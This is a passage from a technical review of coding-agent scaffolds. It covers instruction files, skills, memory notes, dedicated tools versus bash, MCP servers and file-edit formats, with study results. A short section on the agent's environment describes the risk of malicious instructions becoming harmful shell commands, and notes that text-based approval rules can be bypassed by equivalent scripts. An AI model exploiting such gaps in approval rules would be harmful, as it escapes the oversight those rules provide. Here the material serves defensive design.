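The saving depends on the model choosing the right skill from its description. *SkillBrowser* (2026) varied only the number of descriptions shown, keeping the tasks, model and required skill fixed, and found that the model loaded the required skill less often as the number grew. Few public projects have enough skills of their own for this to matter much. In Galster and colleagues' sample, half of the projects with skills had no more than two. Most of the skills they found were just instructions that load later, since 514 of the 601 contained no scripts or other extra files.

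### Tests of instruction files

Gloaguen and colleagues compared agents working with no instruction file, with a file generated by the agent's own setup command, and with the developers' file. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no instruction files, and 138 from CTXBENCH, a new benchmark of less popular Python projects that have them. Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. The table shows average changes compared with having no file.

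| Tasks | File | Resolve rate | Steps per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | −0.5% | +2.5 | +20% |
| CTXBENCH | Generated | −2% | +3.9 | +23% |
| CTXBENCH | Developers' | +2.4% | +3.3 | +19% |

None of the changes in resolve rate was statistically significant. (Other papers cite a drop of about 3% for generated files, which comes from an earlier version of the study.) The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generating the files with a stronger model didn't reliably help.

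The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But the repository overviews common in these files did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Compliance looks less even in real projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared real instruction files with the changes that agents had made and found that agents followed some instructions consistently and others never.

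Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that an AGENTS.md file can save time. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small changes, each at most 100 lines, from ten repositories, with and without the developers' file. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and median output fell by 16.6%. They checked 50 of the changes for obvious failures but did not test whether the changes were correct. They also selected repositories whose files described the project's structure and conventions, so the files may have been unusually suitable.

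A warning in a project instruction file can shorten an agent's running time. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested three Python repositories. The `AGENTS.md` file in one of them, a compiler called opshin, warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt. With the file in its prompt, it ran the suite 2.4 times, and the average attempt took about 23% less time. Codex showed no such saving, and the opshin comparison covered only five tasks.

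Khatri found no clear effect on correctness. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of attempts without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. In the failed attempts that came closest to passing, the cause was usually a mistake in design or implementation rather than a missing fact about the repository. Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because one used Codex and the other Claude, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested both.

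Guidance revised in response to failures produced a clearer gain. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) began with a generated description of each repository. A model then invented ten small bugs, tried to fix each in a single reply, judged the attempts and revised the guidance to address the failures. After three to five rounds, they tested the guidance on SWE-bench Verified with the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It resolved 25.5% of tasks without guidance, 28.3% with the original description and 33.0% with the revised version.

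The revised guidance helped the agent produce a usable patch more often, but about 59% of usable patches were correct whether or not the agent had it. Shepard and Albrecht limited the context window to 16,000 tokens, which left the agent little room to explore. A stronger model with a million-token window needs directions less, so the guidance may not produce the same gain.

### Tests of skills

Skills vary widely in their effect. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which began with 98 public skills, reports changes from a gain of 17.7 points to a loss of 17.0. Skills helped when they supplied steps that the agent would otherwise have skipped, and hurt when the agent copied their templates even where these contradicted the task. Who writes the skill may matter too. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) cites results from a benchmark called SkillsBench, in which skills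 curated by people improved performance but model-written ones did not.

Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026), in *Skill Issue*, tried to improve model-written skills by testing them on changes from a repository's history. They removed changes that developers had merged and asked Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 to restore them, with and without a candidate skill. An optimizer revised the skill after each round. On three Kotlin repositories, a score comparing paired attempts rose by 4.9 points with one optimizer and 0.1 with another. With only 20 to 26 test tasks per repository, neither gain was distinguishable from the variation between reruns. The experiment cost about $2,000.

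How much a skill can add depends on the strength of the agent. Kozyrev and colleagues describe an earlier system, gskill, that raised GPT-5 mini's resolve rate on one repository from 24% to 93% in a minimal scaffold. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 already solved 94.8% of the same benchmark without the skill.

### Notes from earlier tasks

Some agents write their own notes and keep them for later tasks. Cline can save rule files, and Gemini CLI can save individual memories during a session. Codex CLI has a background process that extracts notes from past sessions and merges them. These notes can record how the agent fixed an earlier bug or which approach failed, and they last longer than the progress notes an agent keeps within one long task.

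Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such experience helps in *MemDev-Bench*. They had Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash work through earlier tasks from a repository in chronological order while a memory system built up notes. The agent then used those notes to attempt a later task from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers blocked sites where the agent could find the original fix. Without memory, the agent resolved 73% of tasks with the block in place and 93% when it was removed.

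Memory helped most on tasks that the agent usually failed. On 133 such tasks, with the longest histories, five memory systems raised the average resolve rate from 35.3% to about 40%. On 50 tasks drawn from the 211 that the agent usually solved, the rate fell from 94.0% to 93.3%. Weighting these results by the size of the two groups gives a net gain of only about 1.4 percentage points.

The notes rarely helped the agent find additional files that needed changing. They helped more with choosing lines and edits within files, but they also caused new failures. Chen and colleagues examined failed attempts at tasks that the agent had always solved without memory and found 115 in which the notes had visibly influenced the mistake. Most often the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage, in many cases after identifying the correct files. Adding unrelated tasks to the history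 tended to increase such failures.

Giving the agent the full trajectories of earlier tasks instead of notes cut its steps by about a third. Chen and colleagues suggest that summaries leave out useful details, such as failed attempts and test results. But on the harder tasks, full trajectories used 16 to 33 million input tokens per attempt, compared with about 6 million for the memory systems.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) found less benefit, even though its tasks favored memory. It included only tasks for which a note from earlier work had already helped a reference model, 111 in all. Giving the same notes to five other models raised the resolve rate by 1.1 to 4.5 points for four of them and left the fifth unchanged, but none of the gains was statistically significant. All five models needed fewer steps. When four existing memory systems had to write and select the notes themselves, 11 of 12 combinations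 of model and system did no better than having no memory.

Two of those systems, Mem0 and A-MEM, had improved results on the harder tasks in MemDev-Bench. The difference between the two benchmarks' results may come from the models or from how they received the notes, since *VibeMemBench* supplied a single note before the agent started. *VibeMemBench* also found that the same note could help a weaker model and harm a stronger one. Selection also seems to matter. Shepard and Albrecht report that another benchmark, *SWE Context Bench* (2026), found that curated experience helped while unfiltered experience did not.

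### Stale and wrong instructions

Instruction files often become outdated as the code changes. Xu and Wu cite one survey in which 73.8% of AI configuration files in 441 company repositories had never changed after their first commit. In another, a checker flagged possible references to missing code in 23% of 356 public repositories.

Xu and Wu tested how agents handle outdated conventions by building 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print` instead of logging. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly wrote code that matched the file. Codex converted existing code to the outdated convention in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of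 those 20 broke the project's original tests.

Xu and Wu attribute this to models treating the file as an instruction and the code as a tool result. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool results, partly so that malicious text in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. This training also gives an outdated instruction priority over the current code. Adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, saying that existing code takes priority over conflicting documentation, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. However, in every project they tested, the project's instruction file was outdated and the code was current. If a team has just adopted a new convention and not yet converted its old code, the same sentence would lead the agent to copy the old style.

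An outdated command can waste work without affecting the final patch. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated instructions from real projects in 732 runs of Claude Code, with each instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. One was a command to run tests in a folder that no longer existed. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. They usually passed the command's output through another program to shorten it, so the shell reported success even though no tests had run. In 19 of 40 runs with Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests.

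The agents nearly always recovered and fixed the bug. Sonnet 5.5 needed 7.8 tool calls with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Removing the line didn't reduce the number, because the agent then had to work out how to run the tests. An outdated file location had no effect in 84 runs, because none of the tasks required that file.

No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the same problem would recur in the next session. A scaffold can at least detect some of these cases automatically. In the project described in *Codified Context* (2026), outdated documents had led agents to write conflicting code at least twice. The project runs a script at the start of each session that checks recent commits and adds a warning to the model's input if source files have changed but the documents that describe them have not.

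## Dedicated tools or a plain shell

After an agent finds the right file, it must open the file, change it and run the tests. Some scaffolds give the model a dedicated tool for each of these actions. Others offer only a shell, the program that runs typed commands such as `grep` and `pytest`. A shell can do nearly everything the dedicated tools can, so the choice mainly affects how easily the model can express an action and how much the scaffold can check.

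### From a tool definition to a tool result

A simplified definition of a search tool, ending with the schema that lists its parameters and their types, looks like this:

`{"name": "grep_text", "description": "Search file contents by regular expression", "parameters": {"query": "string", "path": "string"}}`

Real descriptions can be much longer. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, reproduce those of their own scaffold, which explain when to use each tool, what it returns, which errors can occur and what else it changes. When the model calls their `edit_file` tool, the scaffold goes through six steps:

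1. Find the tool and compare the arguments with its schema.
2. Reject any path that leads outside the project folder.
3. Check that the model has read the whole file in this session and that nothing else has changed the file since.
4. Classify the action as allowed, forbidden or in need of approval.
5. Make the edit and, in a Python file, look for problems such as undefined names.
6. Return the changed lines and any problems as the tool result.

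If one of the checks fails, the scaffold returns an error message so the model can correct its request in the next turn.

A clear error message matters because some shell commands fail silently. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the `sed` command, which replaces text, reports success even when the text to replace isn't in the file. In the duration example, a mistyped pattern in turn 4 would have left `durations.py` unchanged, and the agent would have tested the old code as if it were the new. Models also sometimes repeat a call that has already failed. Fan and colleagues' scaffold adds a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the attempt after eight identical failures.

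Scaffolds limit the length of tool results because each one stays in the history. Fan and colleagues cut results at 24,000 characters, or about 6,000 tokens. But a limit can remove essential information, such as an error at the end of a long test log. It therefore helps to include a note that text is missing, with instructions for requesting a shorter result.

### SWE-agent's interface for models

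Much of the research on tools for coding agents goes back to *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which argued that language models are a new kind of software user and need their own interface, just as programmers benefit from a code editor. Shell commands often have dozens of options and may print nothing or far too much. Yang and colleagues proposed what they called an agent-computer interface, with simple commands that do a lot in one step, short but informative feedback, and checks that catch mistakes early.

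SWE-agent's search commands return at most 50 matches. If there are more, the scaffold shows the model none of them and suggests a more specific search. The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The edit command replaces a range of lines and then runs a linter, a program that finds errors in code without running it. If the edit introduces a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the scaffold discards the edit and shows the model what went wrong. When a command succeeds without printing anything, the scaffold tells the model so.

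With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, while an agent with only a shell resolved 7.3%. This gap of 10.7 percentage points is the paper's best-known result, but it slightly overstates the effect of the interface, because only SWE-agent's prompt included a demonstration of how to use the commands. When both agents had a demonstration, SWE-agent resolved 18.0% and the shell agent 11.0%. When neither had one, they resolved 16.3% and 7.3%. The interface itself therefore added 7 to 9 points.

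Yang and colleagues then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time:

| Part | Change | Resolve rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full design | 18.0% | |
| Search | Show matches one by one | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| Search | Remove the search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| File viewer | Show 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| File viewer | Show the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Editor | Remove the linter | 15.0% | −3.0 |
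| Editor | Remove the edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| History | Keep all tool results in full, not only the last five | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Prompt | Remove the demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |

Three points is only nine tasks, so chance could explain the smaller differences. The larger differences have plausible causes in the trajectories. The one-by-one search imitated code editors, in which a person presses "next" until the right match appears. The agents went through every match and used up their budget or context window, so they did worse than with no search commands. Without the edit command, they had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, which is awkward for changes of several lines.

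Editing was difficult for GPT-4 Turbo even with the linter. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of attempts included at least one failed edit. When an agent started an edit, it had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unresolved attempts on SWE-bench Lite. But about half of the unresolved attempts had a wrong or overly narrow fix, which a better interface does little to prevent.

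### Bash alone

The same team later built mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash, the standard shell on most Linux systems. Its central class is about 100 lines of Python. On the project page, the developers say that they emphasized special tools heavily in 2024, but that more capable models no longer need most of them.

Each command runs in a new process, so changing folders in one turn has no effect on the next. To run tests in a subfolder, the model has to write both steps as one command, such as `cd tests && pytest`. The scaffold doesn't need the model provider's tool-calling feature. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes how the scaffold extracts the command from the text of the model's reply, which lets it work with any model. *swe bench verified mini agentic*, a configuration page for the testing framework EvalScope, indicates that the standard SWE-bench setup now uses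 ordinary tool calls and keeps the text format as a fallback.

The SWE-bench team compares models using mini-SWE-agent, which gives every model the same minimal scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro resolves 74% of SWE-bench Verified with it, so a strong model can fix most of these bugs with bash alone. Researchers have to test the same model with bash alone and with dedicated tools to find out whether the tools would still help.

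### Dedicated tools against bash in one scaffold

Fan and colleagues did this as part of a larger experiment. They built a scaffold that let them vary the tools, planning and compaction separately while keeping the main loop the same. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. Each model attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

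The experiment ran each of four models on two benchmarks, and tested each of these eight combinations in 22 settings, for a total of 176. Twenty of the 22 settings paired five approaches to compaction with four context window sizes. Another removed planning, and the last replaced the dedicated tools with bash. The agent attempted each task once per setting, with a limit of 300 steps.

To compare two settings, Fan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which pairs the results for each task. It ignores tasks with the same outcome in both settings. Suppose that b of the remaining tasks succeed only with dedicated tools and c succeed only with bash. If the interface made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to be in either group. The test calculates how often b + c fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly. Fan and colleagues also corrected for the number of comparisons,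 because some will look significant by chance.

The table gives the results with a window of 128,000 tokens and the average cost per task. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two interfaces.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: dedicated tools | SWE-bench Verified: bash | Terminal-Bench: dedicated tools | Terminal-Bench: bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2%* ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4%* ($0.02) |
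| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4%* ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4%* ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

The smallest model did badly with bash largely because it kept calling tools that did not exist. It had apparently learned the names of tools such as file readers during training, and it used them even when the scaffold offered only bash. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only attempts ended after such a call, and the average length of an attempt fell from 71 turns to 15. A scaffold that answered with a list of the available tools might have let some of these attempts continue, so the result doesn't prove that the model couldn't write shell commands.

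The largest model solved 18 more SWE-bench tasks with bash than with dedicated tools, at about half the cost. It made 32% fewer tool calls because it combined several operations in one command or script. It also wrote more code at a time. The median length of its largest edit in a task was 54 lines with bash and 18 with dedicated tools. It returned to previously edited files 1.5 times per task with bash, compared with 4.6 times with dedicated tools.

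Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Mistral-Medium-3.5 scored 23 points lower on SWE-bench Verified without the dedicated tools. It never edited a file in 32.8% of its bash-only attempts, compared with 1.2% of its attempts with the tools, and it failed more often to find the right file. On Terminal-Bench it scored higher with bash alone, but only by six tasks, which wasn't statistically significant. Fan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kind of work each benchmark requires. With every tool available, Mistral used bash for 71.9% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

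The two interfaces differed in more than their tools. The bash setting had different instructions and no web-fetching tool. It also didn't check that the model had read a file before editing it, or automatically report errors after the edit. The results therefore compare two complete interfaces. For the 550B model, the checks may have helped, but less than using bash did, or they may have contributed to the extra cost.

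### A single tool for running code

Another design replaces all the usual tools with one that runs code. The model writes a script that searches, reads and edits in whatever order the task requires, and prints only the parts of the output the model selects. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested this design in two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5.

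Each agent worked in three conditions: with its default tools, with bash and tools for reading and searching but no editing tools, and with only `execute_code`, which runs Python and bash and keeps variables between calls. The agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench and 93 new computation tasks, such as processing data or training a small model, three times in each condition.

Success rates with `execute_code` and with its cheaper alternative differed by less than three percentage points for both agents and both kinds of task, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Costs differed more. The table compares `execute_code` with whichever of the other two conditions was cheaper, after an adjustment for caching.

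| Tasks | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | −24.6% | −6.7% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench | +14.4% (not significant) | −19.9% |

On SWE-bench, Codex with `execute_code` called the model about as often as before but made 17.1 tool calls per attempt instead of 22.9, because one script could replace several commands. The longest tool outputs also shrank. In one Django task, a broad keyword search with the default shell tool matched a lot of unrelated data and reached the tool's limit of about 40,000 characters. At the same point with `execute_code`, the agent ran a narrower search that returned about 1,500 characters. Just removing the editing tools, however, made Codex cost 4.8% more than with its default tools.

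Claude Code had to make every file edit through a Python script, and the model wrote 40% more output tokens on SWE-bench. Most of the extra cost came from difficult tasks. On the 49 tasks that the agent usually solved in every condition, `execute_code` cost only 4.1% more than the default tools. The Codex results depend on the agent following an instruction, because Yang, Yu and Desell could only tell it in the prompt not to use its built-in editing tool. It mostly complied, with 4 recorded uses in the `execute_code` condition, compared with 344 in the default one.

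These models did equally well with very different tools, unlike Nemotron-3 30B and Mistral-Medium-3.5. The choice of tools mainly affects cost when a model handles several interfaces well, but for other models it can determine whether the agent ever edits a file.

### MCP servers and command-line programs

Agents often need services outside the repository, such as an issue tracker. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for a service to publish a list of tools that any compatible scaffold can load. GitHub's MCP server, for example, publishes 44 tools. The agent can do the same work with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, which the model learned to use in training. MCP seems to use more tokens, because most scaffolds send every tool definition with every turn. Published estimates range from about 3 to 35 times as many.

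Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, found no stable difference between MCP and the command line. They gave agents one fixed task on a private GitHub repository: find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. In 13 cases, the same scaffold and model completed the task with both interfaces. The MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Nine of the 13 ratios were between 0.61 and 1.30, which is within the variation between identical runs, typically a factor of 1.5. The factor of 29 came from a 27-billion-parameter model in Codex that made 108 tool calls and used 2.4 million tokens. Agents failed equally often with both interfaces.

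The scaffold made a larger and more consistent difference. With no MCP server attached, the median completed run used 14,660 input tokens in pi, a minimal scaffold, and 410,797 in Claude Code, although the Claude Code figure comes from only two runs. Claude Code sends 27 definitions for its own tools, and its input begins at about 22,000 tokens, which adds up to 440,000 over 20 turns. The task needed hardly any of those tools, since the agent didn't have to find or fix a bug. GitHub also has an unusually good command-line program, and MCP is more useful for services that have none.

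Command-line use has overhead too. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the prompt still has to describe the available commands, their output and how to handle errors, and that benchmarks often leave this overhead out of the comparison.

A scaffold can load tool definitions on demand, much as it loads skills, instead of sending them all. Hermes, another of the scaffolds that Alier Forment and colleagues tested, sends seven definitions instead of all 44. One of the seven tools lists and describes the available operations, and another runs an operation by name. The model receives a description as a tool result only when it calls the first of these tools. This also suits caching, because the list of tools at the start of the input never changes.

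With the MCP server attached, Hermes used a median of 70,836 tokens, while the four scaffolds that sent the whole list of tool definitions used 216,986. Loading definitions on demand probably explains only part of this gap, because even without MCP, Hermes used 83,954 tokens, far fewer than three of the other four. Hermes was the only scaffold in the study that loaded definitions on demand, so Alier Forment and colleagues could not separate the effect of on-demand loading from the effects of Hermes's other differences.

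### Tools that the agent writes

An agent with a shell can also make its own tools by saving scripts and running them later. Xia and colleagues encouraged this in Live-SWE-agent, which builds on mini-SWE-agent. They added instructions for creating tools to the initial prompt, and a reminder after each tool result for the model to consider whether a new tool would help.

Some of the tools that models wrote resembled SWE-agent's. One was an editor that, unlike `sed`, printed a warning when it could not find the text to replace. Others suited a single task and would be unlikely to appear in a general toolset. For a bug in a library catalogue, for example, the agent wrote a script that displayed records stored in MARC, a binary format for bibliographic data.

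On SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent resolved 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points more tasks than mini-SWE-agent with each of four models, and the cost per task rose by at most 12 cents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. Xia and colleagues used published scores for mini-SWE-agent instead of rerunning it, so differences in setup may account for part of the gain. Chance is less likely to explain the whole effect, because all four models improved.

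### What the environment permits

An agent's environment determines what its commands can do. This matters more with a shell, where a single command can delete a folder or upload a file. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* rates the danger of a malicious instruction turning into a harmful command as critical for the command line and medium for MCP. A coding agent with an MCP server usually keeps its shell too, so it still needs protection.

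A container gives the agent a separate file system and set of processes, so a destructive command damages only a disposable copy. Because mini-SWE-agent runs each command independently, it can stay outside the container and send commands in one at a time. An operating-system sandbox is a lighter alternative that lets the agent work on the ordinary machine but prevents its processes from writing outside certain folders or using the network. mini-SWE-agent supports several kinds of container and one such sandbox, bubblewrap.

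Approval rules apply to individual commands. Fan and colleagues' scaffold runs harmless commands such as `git status` and `cat` immediately, refuses `sudo`, `rm -rf` and `git push`, and asks for approval of everything else. Rules based only on the text of a command can miss other ways to do the same thing, such as a Python script that deletes the same files as `rm -rf`. Approval prompts also require somebody to answer them. For their unattended experiments, Yang, Yu and Desell switched off the approval prompts and sandboxes of both agents and discarded each agent's file changes afterwards.

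The environment also limits what the agent can find out. Yang, Yu and Desell deleted each repository's Git history before the agent started, because a later commit could contain the official fix. Fan and colleagues left out web search for a similar reason. These precautions can change a score considerably, as they did in the memory experiment by Chen and colleagues.

Removing an agent's access to a tool works better than telling the agent not to use it. In an early experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues attached GitHub's MCP server in 21 runs without blocking other ways to access the repository. Six runs used only the MCP tools and six used only the shell. Naming the intended interface in the prompt made little difference. They then gave the MCP server its own credentials and removed the shell's. They also ran the command-line agents without an MCP server, and all 25 of these runs with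 recorded tool calls used only the command line.

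## How the model's edits reach the files

A model edits a file by writing text that describes the change, and the scaffold applies it to the file. If the description doesn't match the file, the edit fails or changes the wrong lines, even when the fix is right.

### One change in seven formats

Before the edit in turn 6 of the duration example, the function might look like this, with line numbers on the left:

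```
40  def parse_duration(text):
41      pairs = PATTERN.findall(text)
42      if not text:
43          raise ValueError(text)
44      return sum(int(n) * MINUTES[unit] for n, unit in pairs)
```

Line 42 only checks for empty text, so "abc" passes and the function returns 0. The fix is to replace `text` with `pairs` on that line. Suppose another function in the file also contains the line `if not text:`.

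A line-range replacement gives the first and last line to replace, followed by the new text:

```
{"path": "durations.py", "start": 42, "end": 42, "new": "    if not pairs:"}
```

Exact string replacement gives the old text and the new text. The old text must occur only once in the file, so the model has to include the line above:

```
{"path": "durations.py",
 "old_str": "    pairs = PATTERN.findall(text)\n    if not text:",
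 "new_str": "    pairs = PATTERN.findall(text)\n    if not pairs:"}
```

A search-and-replace block has the same content, but the model writes it as plain text in its reply instead of making a tool call:

```
durations.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    pairs = PATTERN.findall(text)
    if not text:
=======
    pairs = PATTERN.findall(text)
    if not pairs:
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

A unified diff is the format that `git diff` prints. Its `@@` line gives the starting line and the number of lines before and after the change. Minus and plus signs mark removed and added lines, and the other lines are context:

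```
--- durations.py
+++ durations.py
@@ -41,3 +41,3 @@
     pairs = PATTERN.findall(text)
-    if not text:
+    if not pairs:
         raise ValueError(text)
```

Codex's patch format, called V4A, looks similar but has no line numbers. The `@@` line can name the surrounding function instead, and one patch can change several files:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: durations.py
@@ def parse_duration(text):
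     pairs = PATTERN.findall(text)
-    if not text:
+    if not pairs:
*** End Patch
```

In a whole-file rewrite, the model writes out all of `durations.py` again with the one word changed.

Edits keyed to line hashes also require a different read tool. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text. The read tool puts a line number and a hash before each line, such as `42:f1|    if not text:`, and the model uses this tag to identify the line:

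```
{"path": "durations.py", "replace": "42:f1", "new": "    if not pairs:"}
```

The table compares the seven formats, with token counts estimated at four characters per token.

| Format | What the scaffold must match | Common causes of failure | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line range | Line numbers | Wrong numbers, or lines that have moved | 20 |
| Exact string | The old text, exactly once | Miscopied text or whitespace, or text that occurs twice | 40 |
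| Search-and-replace block | The old text, exactly once | The same, or malformed markers | 40 |
| Unified diff | Context and removed lines, usually with line numbers | Wrong numbers or miscopied context | 40 |
| Codex patch | Context and removed lines | Miscopied context or invalid syntax | 40 |
| Whole file | The file's path | Accidental changes elsewhere in the file | 2,300 |
| Line hash | Line number and hash | A wrong tag, or a line that has changed | 20 |

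At the Opus 5.5 output price given earlier, the whole-file rewrite costs about 4.6 cents and the other formats less than a tenth of a cent. The other formats also differ in cost when edits are larger. To delete a function by string replacement, the model has to copy out every line of it, whereas a line range needs only two numbers. Line hashes also add a tag to every line the model reads.

### Wrong numbers and ambiguous text

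Line numbers are the least reliable way to identify code. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to write different edit formats and tested them on short Python editing tasks. Copies that rewrote all the code solved 57.1% of tasks on average. Copies that wrote unified diffs applied only by line number averaged 33.2%, or 37.7% when the input showed line numbers. Locating the edits by surrounding text instead raised the average to 54.4%, and a format that replaced whole functions or other large blocks reached 57.3%. The line-number diffs almost always applied, but many damaged the code. A wrong line number can therefore do more harm than a failed text match, which produces an error.

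The main weakness of string replacement is search text that occurs more than once in a file. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) generated edits automatically from known correct changes, so the results did not depend on a model's skill. Search-and-replace blocks reproduced the intended file in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, and all 11 failures involved repeated search text. Unified diffs had no such failures but used more tokens.

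### Safeguards against bad edits

Reading a file before editing it lets the model copy the current text instead of guessing. *Complementary RL* (2026) includes advice for agents to view the relevant lines first and copy them with their exact whitespace. Fan and colleagues' scaffold enforces this rule.

A user, a code formatter or another agent may also edit the file after the model reads it. Exact string replacement fails only if the change affects the text it has to match. A whole-file rewrite erases the other edit without warning. Fan and colleagues' scaffold prevents both problems by checking whether the file has changed since the last read. Line hashes make this check for each line. The version in oh-my-opencode, an add-on for the OpenCode scaffold, uses hashes of two hexadecimal characters, which allow 256 values, so a different line has about a 1 in 256 chance of passing the check.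 The add-on also applies a group of edits from the bottom of the file upwards, so that one edit doesn't shift the line numbers for the next.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* instead relies partly on the prompt, which tells the model to stop immediately and ask the user if it notices unexpected changes, though an unattended agent has no user to ask.

Fuzzy matching accepts an edit even if its old text only nearly matches the file. Cheng and colleagues' patch tool first looks for an exact match, then for one that ignores differences in whitespace and blank lines. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a tool that tries several ways of applying a badly formatted diff. Looser matching makes the scaffold more likely to change the wrong place, and it needs particular care in Python, where indentation affects what the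 code does.

Fuzzy matching may also help less than expected. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin recorded 134 string-replacement edits by three models, and the fuzzy matcher was never used. Of the 20 failed edits, about 11 contained invented text, about 8 included line numbers that the model had copied from the display, and only one had a whitespace error.

A specific error message can help the model repair a failed edit. In the duration example, "the old text occurs on lines 18 and 42; include more surrounding lines" would be more useful than "edit failed". OpenAI's *Apply Patch* advises developers to return a failed status with a short explanation, so the model can read the file again or simplify the change. If a patch covers several files, the developer must decide whether one failure should undo the whole patch or affect only that file.

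Models can give up even when a retry would work. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) made tools fail for two calls and then work again. In ten of 816 runs, the agent handed the task back with an empty patch, and in all ten the edit tool had failed first. One model, Terra, gave up in 9 of the 15 runs where the edit tool failed first but in none of the 87 where bash did. Part of this difference may come from the earlier choices that led the agent to one tool or the other.

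### String replacement and Aider's 13 formats

Exact string replacement suits models because they can copy text they have just read more reliably than they can count lines. It also includes a check, since the edit is applied only if the old text is in the file. *SWE-Tester* (2026) uses search-and-replace instead of unified diffs in training for similar reasons, and because that format made the training data easier to prepare.

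Rombaut counts this interface in five of the 13 scaffolds he studied, though one of them is Codex, whose patch format is really a diff with context. He argues that the developers of the five arrived at the interface independently, but copying probably helped it spread, since OpenHands and SWE-agent both call their tool `str_replace_editor`, the name of Anthropic's editing tool.

Aider has 13 edit formats because models differ in which ones they can write reliably. According to Aider's *Editing format*, rewriting the whole file is easiest for a model but uses many tokens and limits the size of file it can edit. Aider therefore defaults to whole-file rewriting for lesser-known models and to a format that uses fewer tokens for popular ones. Some of the 13 are small variations, such as one that puts the file path inside the code block because Gemini models often got the usual layout wrong. OpenCode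 also chooses a format according to the model, but only between string replacement and a patch tool.

The edit format can also change what the model writes. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark of refactoring tasks on which GPT-4 Turbo often left comments such as "add the rest here" instead of writing the code. Switching from search-and-replace blocks to unified diffs raised its score from 20% to 61% and cut the number of tasks with such comments from 12 to 4.

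Later models do better with search-and-replace. In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) gave models the old and new versions of 1,000 real files and asked them to write the change in a given format. The table shows how often applying the written change reproduced the new file exactly.

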